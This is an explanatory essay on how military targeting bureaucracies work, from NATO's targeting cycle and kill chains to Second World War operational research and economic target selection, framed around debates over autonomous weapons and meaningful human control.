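# Targeting bureaucracies before autonomous weapons, and what they mean for human control

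## What is a targeting bureaucracy, and what is the argument about autonomous weapons?

A targeting bureaucracy is the set of offices, files, rules and routines by which an armed force turns information about an enemy into approved strikes. Its analysts, planners, weapons specialists and lawyers, many of them far from the fighting, mostly produce documents such as lists, folders, estimates and approvals. Armed forces have worked this way since the Second World War. The most familiar recent case is the American campaign of drone strikes in countries such as Pakistan and Yemen. According to The Intercept (2015), intelligence on a possible target passed through layers of offices at the Pentagon or the CIA to the president, the target had to meet criteria that White House lawyers had set out in classified memos, and permission to fire was then passed down a military chain of command to the remote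 operators.

Most of the documented practice is American or British, and conclusions from it may not apply to armed forces that publish less about themselves. The subject has become pressing because of autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once a person has activated them. Whether these weapons are new in war depends partly on what targeting bureaucracies were already doing.

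### One strike, from nomination to assessment

The fullest public official account of targeting is NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021), which member states have agreed to use, though Belgium, Germany and the United States attached written reservations. It divides the work into a six-phase planning loop called the targeting cycle, which runs from the commander's aims to the assessment of the attack. In *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018), the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof drew on targeting courses, exercises and conversations with more than fifty practitioners, and found that in practice staff work on several phases at once and go back to earlier ones.

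Suppose that during a campaign, an analyst at an air headquarters is looking at satellite pictures and notices what looks like an ammunition depot on the edge of a town.

Phase 1, the setting of aims and guidance, is finished before the analyst looks at the depot. The North Atlantic Council, made up of the member states, has approved broad target sets, such as air defence forces or military supply and storage. The commander of the joint task force, who directs the land, sea and air forces together, has turned the council's aims into narrower objectives, with limits and a way to measure success. The depot falls within an approved set. If it did not, the commander would have to ask the council for approval (Roorda 2015, *NATO's Targeting Process*).

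In phase 2, target development, the air headquarters nominates the depot. The depot goes on a list of candidates and gets an electronic folder recording where it is, what it does and why it matters. Analysts study the supply system it belongs to, because the value of hitting one depot depends on how much the others can make up for its loss. A thorough study of a whole target system can take many months. Intelligence staff then vet the folder, checking that the information is right and that the building does what the analyst thinks it does. Next, a board decides whether to validate the target. The commander chairs the board or delegates that role, and operations, intelligence and legal staff support it. The board considers whether a strike would serve the commander's objectives, whether the law and the rules of engagement (the orders that govern when troops may use force) allow it, and what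 would happen if nobody attacked the depot. A depot that passes goes on the joint target list. Staff may instead put it on a restricted list of targets that may be attacked only under stated conditions. They keep a separate no-strike list for protected sites such as hospitals.

Phase 3 is capabilities analysis. Weaponeers, the specialists who match weapons to targets, work out what type of munition the strike needs and how many. Certified analysts prepare a collateral damage estimate, a standard calculation of the civilian harm the strike is likely to cause. NATO has no method of its own and uses the American one. The analysts look at what stands near the depot, then change the weapon, the method or the time of the attack to reduce the expected harm.

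In phase 4, a coordination board reviews the proposed targets, and the commander approves, suspends or rejects them. The board includes representatives of each component of the force and advisers on law and politics. Some especially sensitive targets need approval from NATO's strategic headquarters or from national governments. The approved document, the joint prioritised target list, is a formal order to attack. The depot is now on the list, and the headquarters that nominated it may not be the one that has to bomb it.

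Phase 5 covers mission planning and execution. The unit that receives the task repeats much of the earlier work in finer detail, choosing the direction and time of attack and checking civilian movements nearby again. Then a crew releases the weapon. Phase 6 is assessment. Intelligence staff estimate the damage to the depot, to its function and to the supply system around it, while operations staff examine how the munition performed. They recommend either attacking again or removing the depot from the list. This phase has a known weakness. Ekelhof notes that harm to civilians may not be visible from the air, and that establishing it can take people on the ground.

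The crew does only a small part of targeting. A Pentagon intelligence specialist told Ekelhof that intelligence staff do roughly 85 to 90 per cent of it.

### The kill chain, and attacks in a hurry

Unlike a depot, a mobile missile launcher can move before it is attacked. *Iran war shows how AI speeds up military 'kill chains'* (Jones and Kinsella, 2026) describes how Iraqi crews in the 1991 Gulf War fired Scud missiles from mobile launchers and drove away. By the time American radar had found the launch site, the launcher could be miles off. Problems like this gave importance to the kill chain, the sequence of steps from detecting something to attacking it and assessing the result.

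The American version has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000), the wording grew out of an October 1996 speech by General Ronald Fogleman, then head of the US Air Force. He predicted that it would become possible to "find, fix or track, and target" anything moving on the earth's surface, and "engage" and "assess" were added later. A writer in War on the Rocks, a defence journal, credits General John Jumper with developing the procedure itself in the late 1990s.

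In an attack on a missile launcher, the "find" step begins when a sensor picks up an object that may be a launcher, and staff decide whether it deserves attention. In the "fix" step, they identify it, establish its coordinates and judge how long the opportunity to attack will last. They then "track" it so as not to lose it or mistake another lorry for it, and watch how civilians move in the area. In the "target" step, which uses the word in a narrow sense, staff choose the weapon, complete the collateral damage estimate and other checks, and obtain final approval. They then "engage" the launcher by attacking it, and "assess" whether the attack worked. NATO adds an "exploit" step before "assess" to take advantage of any opportunity that the attack opens up.

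Ekelhof places this chain inside phase 5 of the targeting cycle, so it begins only after the lists exist. Other writers use "kill chain" for the whole process from detection to destruction. Baker's *Kill Chain* (2026) treats it as a bureaucratic framework for organising those steps, and people use this wider sense when they speak of "compressing" the kill chain. For a sense of the compression, Jones and Kinsella note that in the Second World War it could take weeks or months to get from collecting photographs to a finished target package.

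NATO calls planned attacks deliberate targeting. Staff know that the target exists, have put it through the targeting cycle, and either schedule the strike or hold it ready on call. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that turn up unexpectedly or too late for the plan, usually within the current 24 hours. Staff must complete the same checks in whatever time they have. Forces can shift from deliberate to dynamic targeting without meaning to. According to Ekelhof, NATO members ran out of prepared targets within days or weeks in the Balkans in the late 1990s and again in Libya in 2011. A force that runs out of prepared targets is left reacting to events.

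A time-sensitive target is one that commanders have designated in advance as needing an immediate response, because it is dangerous or will soon be gone. They may attack it through either deliberate or dynamic targeting. They can act quickly because they have already made many of the decisions and recorded them in a table. In NATO's sample table, staff are to attack a loaded Scud launcher at once with anything available if the launcher is within range of allied forces or key infrastructure. The table also sets the permitted level of collateral damage and lists the joint commander as the person who must approve the attack. A component commander can approve an attack on a dangerous anti-aircraft missile battery, but an attack on an enemy political leader needs approval from NATO's Supreme Allied Commander Europe.

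The targeting cycle does not govern soldiers in close combat or anyone acting in self-defence, so much of the killing in any war takes place outside it.

### Three legal rules

Three rules of international humanitarian law, the law that regulates how wars are fought, come up at every stage.

Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting, and fighters gain protection when they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight.

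Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The test is what the commander expected from the information available, regardless of the outcome. The rule sets no numerical limit on civilian harm, so NATO treats the collateral damage estimate as an aid to the commander's judgement, not a replacement for it.

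Attackers must take precautions to spare civilians. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and cancel or suspend an attack if the target proves not to be military or the harm looks excessive. Roorda adds that where several targets offer a similar advantage, the law requires attackers to choose the one that endangers civilians least.

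Legal advisers attend throughout, but the commander remains responsible for the decision. Allies also interpret the rules differently. NATO instructs its staff, when in doubt, to presume that an object normally used by civilians is not contributing to military action. The United States rejected that presumption in a written reservation, arguing that customary law contains no such presumption and that it might demand more certainty than combat allows. The disagreement matters here because much of the record is American.

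### Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes this body of law, defines autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) as weapons that, after a person activates them, select one or more targets and apply force to them without human intervention. Many states share this definition. The weapon's sensors measure features of the surroundings such as heat, shape, speed or a radar signal, and it strikes when the readings match a generalised "target profile".

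The definition does not mention artificial intelligence, and it covers some crude weapons, such as landmines. It also covers the rapid-fire guns on warships that shoot down incoming missiles, when they are set to fire without waiting for an order, and certain loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they detect something to hit. It does not cover a drone that only flies itself, or a missile that locks on to a target somebody has already picked. Apart from mines, armed forces have mostly used autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians, with an operator able to intervene. The ICRC reports a trend towards using them under looser conditions and against a wider range of targets.

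These weapons differ from others in how little the user knows when activating them. According to the ICRC, users do not choose, and probably will not know, which person or object will trigger a strike, or exactly when and where it will happen. Roorda compares weapons by when people lose the ability to influence the violent effect. A sniper loses it on pulling the trigger. A person still decides to launch a machine programmed to search an area for enemy tanks, but people lose that ability at launch, and the shot may come much later.

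Decision-support systems are software that proposes or ranks targets, or otherwise helps with targeting, while a person formally decides. The ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons excludes them. Many are mundane, such as the programs staff have used for years to estimate collateral damage or calculate how many bombs a target needs. Project Maven is more ambitious. The US Defense Department began it in 2017 to analyse drone and satellite imagery, and according to The Cipher Brief it grew into an integrated system that identifies targets and pairs them with weapons. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, similarly described AI tools in the 2026 war with Iran as a way to sift data so that leaders could decide faster.

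The boundary between the two categories is therefore formal. Software that suggests a building for an officer to approve is decision support, however briefly the officer looks. A weapon that itself matches a building to a profile and fires is autonomous, even if an officer carefully chose the area and the hour.

### The two claims

Meaningful human control is a proposed standard under which people must understand, direct and answer for each use of force. Ekelhof reports that more than two dozen states had endorsed it or something similar by 2018, without agreeing on what it requires.

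One of two competing claims about autonomous weapons is that they remove a choice that a person always used to make. On this view, however many offices handled a file, someone finally directed force at a particular target, at a particular time and place, and could have declined. The ICRC holds that removing this choice creates legal difficulties that do not exist, or not to the same degree, when a user aims at a specific target. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* makes a practical version of the argument, that human input in the earlier phases cannot replace control over the weapon in use.

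The other claim is that autonomous weapons automate what organisations had already made routine. On this view, the person at the end of the chain was often carrying out a decision already made by analysts, criteria and boards, and a weapon that strikes whatever fits a profile uses sensors to do the matching that an office did with files. Baker makes a similar argument about the American strike that hit a girls' school in Iran in February 2026. For Baker, the real question is the bureaucratic one of what had happened to the kill chain, rather than whether the chatbot Claude had picked the school, as many people asked. Longreads (2026) summarises the thesis as being about human decisions meant to remove humans from decision-making.

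Even if autonomy continues an old routine, that does not settle whether autonomy is acceptable. Roorda also looks at the whole process rather than the weapon alone, and concludes that such weapons may be lawful in many situations, provided that people keep making the critical decisions about their use. Baker finds ample room for error and tragedy in the same kind of process.

The dispute is partly about how people approved targets in the past, which historical records can help answer. If autonomous weapons remove human judgement, there should be records of people weighing particular targets and sometimes stopping a strike, whereas if they only mechanise a routine, approvals should seldom have changed what the lists and criteria had already produced.

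## How did operations research turn attacks into calculations?

British commands in the Second World War left detailed records of how they chose their methods of attack, partly because they employed civilian scientists to study the fighting as it happened. This work, called operational research in Britain and operations research in the United States, used data and mathematics to choose tactics and allocate forces. The scientists' problems ranged from the depth at which a bomb should explode to the number of Germans a bomber fleet could make homeless.

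### Scientists in the commands

Operations research grew out of radar. According to the Air Ministry's *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963), researchers from the Bawdsey radar station formed a section at Fighter Command's headquarters in September 1939. The physicist Patrick Blackett set up a similar group for Anti-Aircraft Command in September 1940. In March 1941 he became scientific adviser to the head of Coastal Command, the part of the Royal Air Force (RAF) that protected shipping and hunted submarines, and in June he took charge of a new research section there. Bomber Command got its own section that September. In January 1942 Blackett left for the Admiralty to run naval operational research.

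These groups were small. Coastal Command's section never had more than about twenty-five members, who included physicists, mathematicians, communications experts, physiologists and biologists, according to Lancaster University. They worked beside the air and naval staff, studied the records of past sightings and attacks, and refused to become a routine statistics office. They often contradicted accepted RAF doctrine. McCue notes in *Blackett's War*, a review of Budiansky's history of the same name, that they also tended to find the most useful problems themselves. The US Navy set up its own group in 1942 after reading a paper by Blackett, and Bomber Command's section trained the analysts of the American Eighth Air Force.

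### How deep should a depth charge explode?

Aircraft attacked U-boats, the German submarines, with depth charges set to explode at a given depth or after a given delay. In the first two years of the war, the usual depth setting was 100 to 150 feet. According to McCue, this was based on staff estimates of how deep a U-boat could get in the time between its dive and the aircraft's arrival overhead, which averaged about 50 seconds.

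The physicist E. J. Williams, who worked with Blackett, analysed the attacks made up to August 1941. Crews had definitely sunk the U-boat in about 1 per cent of them and probably sunk it in another 2.5 per cent. Williams saw that it was a mistake to plan for the average boat. In 50 seconds it could turn in any direction as well as dive, so the attacking crew could only guess where it was. But in about 40 per cent of attacks the boat was still visible or had been out of sight for less than 15 seconds. Williams estimated that such a boat was potentially about ten times as important a target as one that had been under for longer. A 250-pound charge killed only within some 15 to 20 feet, so one set to the standard depth of 100 feet did little harm to a boat at the surface, where crews had their best chances.

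He recommended a shallower setting and a tighter pattern of charges. The shallower setting had to wait for a new trigger, because no existing one worked at less than 100 feet, and one that worked at 25 feet did not arrive until July 1942. The section also pressed for stronger explosive, which would enlarge the lethal sphere around each charge. The chance of catching a boat inside that sphere rises with the cube of its radius, so a 20 per cent larger radius makes an attack about 75 per cent more likely to succeed. Charges with a more powerful filling arrived in April 1942.

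The share of attacks on visible U-boats that proved lethal rose from 2 or 3 per cent in 1941 to about 40 per cent in 1944. The Air Ministry gives part of the credit to the section, alongside the naval staff at the headquarters. Williams's idea was not entirely new, since a paper of December 1939 had already made the point about surfaced boats. The air staff knew it, but the settings had not changed. The analysts also misjudged two low-level bombsights. They promoted one that failed and were pessimistic about one that later worked. Crews sank more U-boats by eye than with any sight.

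### How large should a convoy be?

At the Admiralty, Blackett began by studying how well escorts protected convoys and ended up asking how many merchant ships a convoy should contain. The Royal Navy's doctrine was to avoid very large convoys. Blackett found that convoys lost about the same number of ships whatever their size, so each ship was safer in a large one. Before recommending larger convoys, he asked himself which size he would choose if his own children had to cross the Atlantic.

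American naval analysts found the same pattern. *Convoying and Escorting of Shipping* includes figures for 114 convoys that crossed part of the western North Atlantic between July 1942 and March 1943. The last column below is an estimate of the share of ships lost, based on the middle of each size range.

| Merchant ships in convoy | Average escorts | Ships sunk per convoy | Approximate share sunk |
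|---|---|---|---|
| 10–29 | 6.5 | 0.9 | 4.5% |
| 30–49 | 6.4 | 1.0 | 2.5% |
| 50–69 | 6.8 | 1.0 | 1.7% |

The reason is partly geometrical. A U-boat firing from the side could reach only three or four columns of ships, however large the convoy, and a salvo of four torpedoes typically sank one ship or slightly more. Large convoys were also harder to find than the same ships sailing separately. The analysts estimated that the distance at which a U-boat could detect a convoy grew roughly with the cube root of the number of ships. By that estimate, a convoy of 64 ships could be detected from four times as far as a single ship, but there was one target to find instead of 64, so U-boats would make about one-sixteenth as many contacts. Large convoys were also easier to escort, because escorts guard the perimeter, which only about doubles when the number of ships quadruples.

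The analysts conceded that losses were too few for the statistics to be beyond question, and air cover also did much to reduce sinkings. Large convoys also caused delays, since ships waited longer in port for them to assemble. In one example, increasing a convoy from 30 ships to 90 lengthened the round trip by a fifth. Whether to convoy at all depended on how long the war would last. With assumed loss rates of 4 per cent a month in convoy and 20 per cent outside it, independent ships would have delivered more cargo in total for the first six or seven months. The analysts therefore had to say what the shipping was for before they could recommend anything.

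Some commanders resented this kind of reasoning. When Blackett and Williams recommended sending bombers to patrol for U-boats in the Bay of Biscay, Air Marshal John Slessor objected that nobody could forecast a battle "by doing sums". McCue judges that events mostly supported the scientists.

### The arithmetic of the dehousing memorandum

Meanwhile, Bomber Command had taken up area bombing, which meant attacking whole districts of towns at night, because its crews could not reliably hit anything smaller. By early 1942 the navy wanted the bombers for the war at sea, and the government hinted in Parliament that it might reconsider the policy. On 30 March Lord Cherwell (the physicist Frederick Lindemann), Churchill's personal adviser, sent the prime minister the short minute now known as the dehousing memorandum. The British official history, *The Strategic Air Offensive Against Germany 1939-1945*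 (Webster and Frankland, 1961), prints the whole text. The calculation runs as follows.

1. One ton of bombs dropped on a built-up area demolishes 20 to 40 dwellings and makes 100 to 200 people homeless. Cherwell based this on German raids on Birmingham, Hull and other places.
2. A bomber flies about 14 operations before it is lost and carries about 3 tons each time, so it drops about 40 tons in its lifetime.
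3. If all those bombs fall on built-up areas, one bomber makes 4,000 to 8,000 people homeless.
4. British factories will produce about 10,000 bombers by the middle of 1943. Together these can carry 400,000 tons. If only half lands on built-up areas, that is 200,000 tons.
5. At 100 to 200 people per ton, 200,000 tons makes 20 to 40 million people homeless. More than 22 million Germans lived in the 58 towns with over 100,000 inhabitants.

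Cherwell did not write out the final multiplication, but it leads to his conclusion that most of the inhabitants of those towns, about a third of the German population, would lose their homes. He then turned from arithmetic to morale, reporting that losing a house seemed to damage it more than losing friends or even relatives. Hull had shown signs of strain after losing a tenth of its houses, and Bomber Command could do ten times as much harm to each of the 58 towns. He saw "little doubt" that this would break the people's spirit.

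### Tizard, Blackett and the surveys

The air minister, Sir Archibald Sinclair, and the head of the RAF, Sir Charles Portal, found the calculation convincing but told Churchill that it depended on four conditions. The factories had to deliver the bombers, the bombers had to survive an average of thirteen or fourteen operations, half the bombs had to find their targets, and nobody could divert the force to other work.

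Sir Henry Tizard, the scientist who had championed radar before the war, attacked three of these conditions with his own figures. The production programme allowed for 8,115 bombers after Coastal Command had taken its share, but experience suggested that only 85 per cent would be built, so he expected about 7,000. If they all flew 14 operations before the middle of 1943, all would be destroyed, and Bomber Command would end the period no larger than it began. He thought that if the force was allowed to grow, Britain could drop only half of Cherwell's tonnage. He also doubted that the towns would be easy to find and hit at night, because Gee, the new radio navigation aid, had a limited range and would be useful for only a limited time, so he thought it unsafe to count on more than a quarter of the bombs finding their targets. That left at most 50,000 tons on built-up areas, a quarter of what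 Cherwell's figures implied.

Tizard still expected this to do three or four times as much damage as the Germans had done to Hull and Birmingham. He told Sinclair that he did not "disagree fundamentally" with the bombing policy. He objected that it would be decisive only with a far larger force, about 4,000 front-line aircraft and 1,000 replacements a month, and that Britain might lose the war elsewhere while it tried. Cherwell replied that he had used the round figure of 10,000 partly to save Churchill the arithmetic, and that even Tizard's level of attack would be "catastrophic".

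*Massacre by miscalculation* (Wilkie, 1994) gives Blackett's objection second-hand, repeating an account that the novelist and wartime official C. P. Snow gave in 1960. According to Snow, Tizard found Cherwell's estimate five times too high, Blackett independently found it six times too high, and a survey after the war showed that it had been ten times too high. These multiples need some caution, because Snow remembered a forecast that half the houses in every town of over 50,000 people would be destroyed, which is not what the printed minute contains.

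Published damage figures support Snow, but only roughly. The US Strategic Bombing Survey (1945) estimated that Allied bombing had made 7.5 million Germans homeless, destroyed or badly damaged about a fifth of the country's dwellings, and killed some 300,000 civilians. The number made homeless was about a third of what Cherwell had expected, after nearly seven times the tonnage he had counted on and two more years of war. Much of that tonnage was aimed at targets other than towns, so these totals do not give a fair figure for damage per ton.

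Cherwell's estimate can be checked more closely against a raid on Lübeck two nights before the date on his minute. According to the Canadian official history, 234 aircraft carried about 303 tons of bombs to the town in clear skies under a nearly full moon, and the attack made 15,000 people homeless, or about 50 for each ton carried. If half the bombs miss, Cherwell's figures imply 50 to 100 per ton, so an outstandingly successful raid only just reached the bottom of his range. Webster and Frankland add an objection that Tizard did not make, which is that if one ton makes 100 people homeless, 40 tons will not necessarily make 4,000 homeless. One reason is that some of the later bombs fall on houses already in ruins.

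Wilkie overstates the role of Cherwell's arithmetic in concluding that an error in it caused the deaths of hundreds of thousands of civilians. The air staff had devised the bombing policy in late 1941, and a directive of 14 February 1942 had put it into effect before Cherwell wrote his minute. The RAF's director of bomber operations, J. W. Baker (1942), in *Minute, J.W. Baker to Norman Bottomley*, found Cherwell's tonnage very close to an estimate by the air commander Arthur Tedder, and agreed that 250,000 tons would be enough. The study of the bombed British towns, *Quantitative study of the total effects of air-raids* (1942), is dated nine days after Cherwell's minute, though he may have seen its findings earlier. Webster and Frankland argue more persuasively that the figures seemed probable only to people who already believed in the policy. Cherwell's minute mattered because Churchill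 trusted him and it came when the bombing offensive needed a defender.

### Why Bomber Command's own analysts did not object

The physicist Freeman Dyson joined Bomber Command's research section in July 1943, aged nineteen. In *A Failure of Intelligence*, Dyson (2006) attributes the section's silence about strategy to the position of its chief, Basil Dickins, a civil servant whose career depended on telling the commander, Sir Arthur Harris, what he wanted to hear. Blackett could threaten to resign because he had an academic post to return to, and the admirals respected him as a former naval officer. Dickins had neither advantage, and gave Harris "information rather than advice". In a 1998 interview, Web of Stories' *The people at Operations Research in Bomber Command*, Dyson added that people of Blackett's calibre could not get into Bomber Command at all. The section's staff mostly stayed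 in their offices at headquarters because the command disliked civilians wandering around the squadrons.

Some of the work was very good. Crews strayed from the bomber stream, the dense column they were supposed to fly in, because they feared collisions. Dyson found seven reliable cases over Germany in which heavy bombers had collided and returned. Training flights over England suggested three fatal collisions for each one that crews survived, which gave an estimated 21 fatal collisions, or 42 aircraft lost in about 60,000 flights. That loss rate was 0.07 per cent, compared with usual total losses of about 5 per cent, so crews were safer staying in the stream.

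Other findings had no effect. Dyson found that experienced crews died at the same rate as new ones, but the command never accepted it. He and his superior Reuben Smeed wanted to remove two gun turrets from each bomber, which would have cut the crew from seven to five and made the aircraft 50 miles an hour faster. Dickins never pressed the idea on Harris.

In the winter of 1943–44 Harris sent sixteen heavy attacks against Berlin. The command lost 492 bombers and more than 3,000 aircrew, while, Dyson writes, industrial production in the city kept rising. In another part of his Web of Stories interview, Dyson said that nobody told the command its basic strategy was wrong, and that Blackett would have.

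Dyson was a junior member of the section, and he recorded this memory more than fifty years later, plainly bitter about Dickins. Parts of his account fit other evidence. The Air Ministry, which thought highly of the section, wrote that its special role in debates on radio countermeasures was to present the facts clearly so that others could judge, which is close to what Dyson complained of. Webster and Frankland portray Harris as treating the other side of a question as an obstruction.

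But Dyson puts too much weight on one man's courage. Blackett had the independence that Dickins lacked, yet his criticism of Cherwell's figures in 1942 did not change the policy. McCue writes that Blackett's analyses "could gain no traction" in the argument over whether bombers should fight U-boats or bomb Europe until American insistence settled part of it. An independent adviser could change a depth setting, but Churchill and the air staff decided whether to attack cities, and they had more at stake than whether the calculations were right.

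### Did the method displace the purpose?

Kevin Baker's *Kill Chain* summarises two historians who disagree about the analysts' effect on bombing. Michael Sherry, in *The Rise of American Air Power* (1987), argues that people refining the technique of bombing stopped asking what it was for. Sherry's evidence includes the language analysts had adopted by 1944. They counted working hours lost per ton of bombs, and one British evaluation treated a bomber as a capital asset that paid for itself in a single sortie against a German city, with everything after that "clear profit". William Thomas replies that armed forces had been turning experience into systematic procedure for decades, so the analysts did not impose this way of thinking.

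Thomas is right that much of operations research formalised ideas that officials and servicemen already had. British officials were multiplying tons of bombs by casualties per ton before any operational research section existed. Airminded's *Repost* cites a 1937 official estimate that a sixty-day air war would kill 600,000 people. Coastal Command's airmen had asked to repaint the undersides of their aircraft before the scientists took up camouflage. The account works less well for convoys, where Blackett's result contradicted what officers believed. According to *Some Reflections upon the Battle of the Atlantic, 1939-1945*, a naval reserve officer named Appleyard had worked out the mathematics of convoy defence in the First World War, and the Admiralty printed his analysis in 1918, but it went unheeded.

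Sherry's argument fits Dyson's section well but the dispute of 1942 badly. The section measured bombing accuracy and aircraft losses. By Dyson's account, its members understood by March 1944 that the campaign was failing, yet still confined themselves to saving crews. In 1942, however, Tizard used figures to ask questions about purpose: whether the bombing would win the war by 1943 and what Britain might lose by trying. Those questions were shut out because the people asking them lacked standing with Churchill, who listened to Cherwell far more than to Tizard. The two historians can both be right, because the habit of calculating could come from the officers and still narrow what the analysts felt able to ask.

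### Saving lives and choosing victims

The same methods were used for different purposes. Blackett's convoy calculation saved merchant sailors and did not involve choosing whom to attack. Williams's work on depth charges made killing more efficient, but the targets were enemy warships that crews were already attacking.

Bomber Command's calculations are harder to classify because protecting the crews was humane but also kept the bombing going. Crews first dropped strips of metallised paper to confuse German radar in a July 1943 attack on Hamburg, and lost 12 of 791 aircraft that night. Dyson reckoned that the strips had saved about 180 airmen. Three nights later the command returned to Hamburg and started a firestorm that killed about 40,000 people.

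Cherwell's calculation differed because it was meant to increase the number of civilians made homeless. The towns chosen were those with more than 100,000 inhabitants, and the minute mentions factories only as incidental damage. People counted towards the total without anyone having to establish anything about them or their street. The air forces relied on economists to choose particular factories, because that took far more information than a census could supply.

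## How did factories and cities become entries in a target file?

To bomb a particular factory, an air force has to know where it is, what it makes and how much its loss would hurt the enemy. According to *Piercing the Fog* (Kreis, Cochran and colleagues, 1996), the intelligence the American air force needed did not exist when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, and airmen had to build organisations to collect it while they were fighting.

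The American bombers that began reaching England in 1942 were too few to attack German industry as a whole, so their commanders planned to hit a few carefully chosen targets by daylight. The air force had no staff who could do the necessary studies, so the commanders asked for civilians. In September 1942 a group of scholars, mostly from the Office of Strategic Services, the wartime American intelligence agency, formed the Economic Objectives Unit in London, which later writers usually call the Enemy Objectives Unit. One member was the economist W. W. Rostow, whose account in *The Beginnings of Air Targeting* is the fullest inside description of the unit's work, but a partisan one.

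### Aiming points

The Eighth Air Force, the American bomber force in England, first asked the unit to study individual factories. For each one, the analysts wrote an aiming-point report describing how important the plant was to its industry, what went on in each building, how easily bombs could interrupt the process and how long repairs would take. They worked out which part of the site the bombers should destroy to cause the largest and longest loss of output. They used reports from the ground, prisoner interrogations and aerial photographs. They also visited at least one British factory that used the same process and asked its manager which sections mattered most. In 18 months they produced 285 of these reports.

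The reports described targets more precisely than aircraft could bomb them. Rostow concedes that American "precision" bombing was pattern bombing, and that very few plants were larger than the smallest pattern of bombs the aircraft could lay, so the centre of the plant was usually a good enough aiming point. British intelligence officers thought the unit's interest in particular buildings showed undue optimism and even "faint morbidity". But the reports gave the air force a standard way to organise what it knew about a target, and its staff used them to assess damage and decide what to ask prisoners.

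### Strength, wastage and time

Planners who knew how to wreck a cable works still had to decide whether to attack one. At the end of 1942 a British handbook recommended hitting the largest plants in a variety of industries, without explaining why. The American air force asked the unit which industries the whole German economy depended on. The unit found both approaches too vague. By January 1943 its members had agreed that planners should start from a defined military aim and a date for achieving it, and weigh the damage to the enemy against the resources the attack would use up. They should then concentrate on the fewest targets that would achieve the aim and keep those targets out of action.

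The analysts also had to allow for the ways an economy can absorb a loss, and they developed a vocabulary for this, which Stephen Collier and Andrew Lakoff explain in the magazine Limn. "Cushion" meant the reserves an enemy could draw on. "Depth" meant the time between destroying a target and affecting supplies to the armed forces. A ball-bearing factory has considerable depth, because its bearings have to go into an engine, and the engine into an aircraft, before any squadron feels the shortage. "Substitutability" meant how easily the enemy could use something else instead.

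To compare industries, the unit treated each type of weapon as a stock that losses reduced and new production replenished. It divided the number in service by the monthly losses, or wastage, to get a turnover time, which is how long the stock would last without new production. The unit's figures from April 1943 include the following.

| German equipment | In first-line service | Monthly production | Monthly wastage | Turnover time |
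|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 2,000 | 650 | 650 | 3 months |
| All operational aircraft | 5,000 | 1,300 | 1,300 | 4 months |
| Tanks | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 months |
| Submarines | 300 | 22 | 6 | 50 months |
| Army trucks | 400,000 | 6,000 | 8,000 | 50 months |

Germany's air force would shrink within weeks if aircraft production stopped, but most of the country's submarines would remain a year after submarine production stopped. The unit therefore recommended bombing aircraft factories and sinking submarines at sea.

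The planners also used the table to estimate timing. General Henry Arnold, the head of the American air force, had asked when to bomb before an invasion of Europe. The unit answered that even on optimistic assumptions, five months would pass between the end of all ball-bearing production and the loss of half of Germany's fighters. At 650 losses a month, those 1,000 fighters would be gone in about a month and a half, so the answer implies that bearings already in stock or in the production pipeline would last the other three and a half months. For tanks the total was nine months. The bombers would therefore have to attack bearings as early as possible before the invasion. Rostow describes the underlying figures as order-of-magnitude estimates, good enough for ranking industries but not for forecasting.

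### Ball bearings and oil

In June 1943 the Allied air staffs adopted a plan that concentrated on single-engined fighters and ball bearings. The turnover table supported the choice of fighters, which were also the main threat to the bombers. The planners chose bearings because a few plants supplied all of German arms production. They expected Germany to protect fighter production from any shortage of bearings. Rostow writes that many airmen never understood this and treated the two targets as one, which he attributes to "effective salesmanship but not clear thinking".

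About half of Germany's bearings came from plants around Schweinfurt. On 17 August 1943, 200 American bombers attacked the town and 36 were lost, but the plants' output in September fell to 35 per cent of its earlier level. On 14 October, 228 bombers went back. The Germans shot down 62, each with a crew of about ten, and damaged another 138. The Americans could not sustain such losses, so they suspended deep raids without fighter escort and did not attack Schweinfurt again for four months. In that time German officials dispersed the industry, drew on stocks and redesigned equipment to use other types of bearing. The US Strategic Bombing Survey later found no evidence that the attacks had any measurable effect on essential war production.

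Cushion and substitution, which the unit had put at the centre of its theory, saved the German arms industry. The theory also required persistent attacks, which the bombers could not survive in 1943. The unit identified the right factors but misjudged the quantities, and its plan, which had looked efficient on paper, led to the loss of hundreds of aircrew in two afternoons.

Its next proposal, to attack oil, did better. The unit drafted the plan in February 1944, after a week of heavy attacks had weakened the German fighter force. Germany and its allies got over 90 per cent of their fuel from 23 synthetic plants and 31 refineries, and their stocks would cover only several months of operations. General Dwight Eisenhower, who commanded the invasion, at first rejected the plan in favour of bombing railway yards, because nobody could guarantee that attacking oil would affect the fighting in France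 in time. Bombers attacked the synthetic plants in May. *Targeting Organizations* (Schmidt, 1993), a thesis by an American air force officer, reports that intercepted German messages revealed general fuel shortages later that month, so Rostow's account is not the only evidence for the oil plan.

### From bottlenecks to burning cities

The London unit opposed area bombing throughout the war. When somebody proposed in 1944 that the Americans join the RAF in massive attacks on Berlin, the unit replied that the Germans had coped even with the destruction of Hamburg. Cherwell's case for dehousing did not persuade its economists. In the war against Japan, though, similar methods of analysis led to the burning of whole cities.

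Several American agencies were studying Japanese targets separately, and none had all the intelligence. In September 1944 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, replaced this arrangement with the Joint Target Group in Washington. One section studied the Japanese war economy. Another calculated how vulnerable each target was and how many weapons it would take to destroy it. Others recommended priorities and produced standard maps and lists that gave every target a number.

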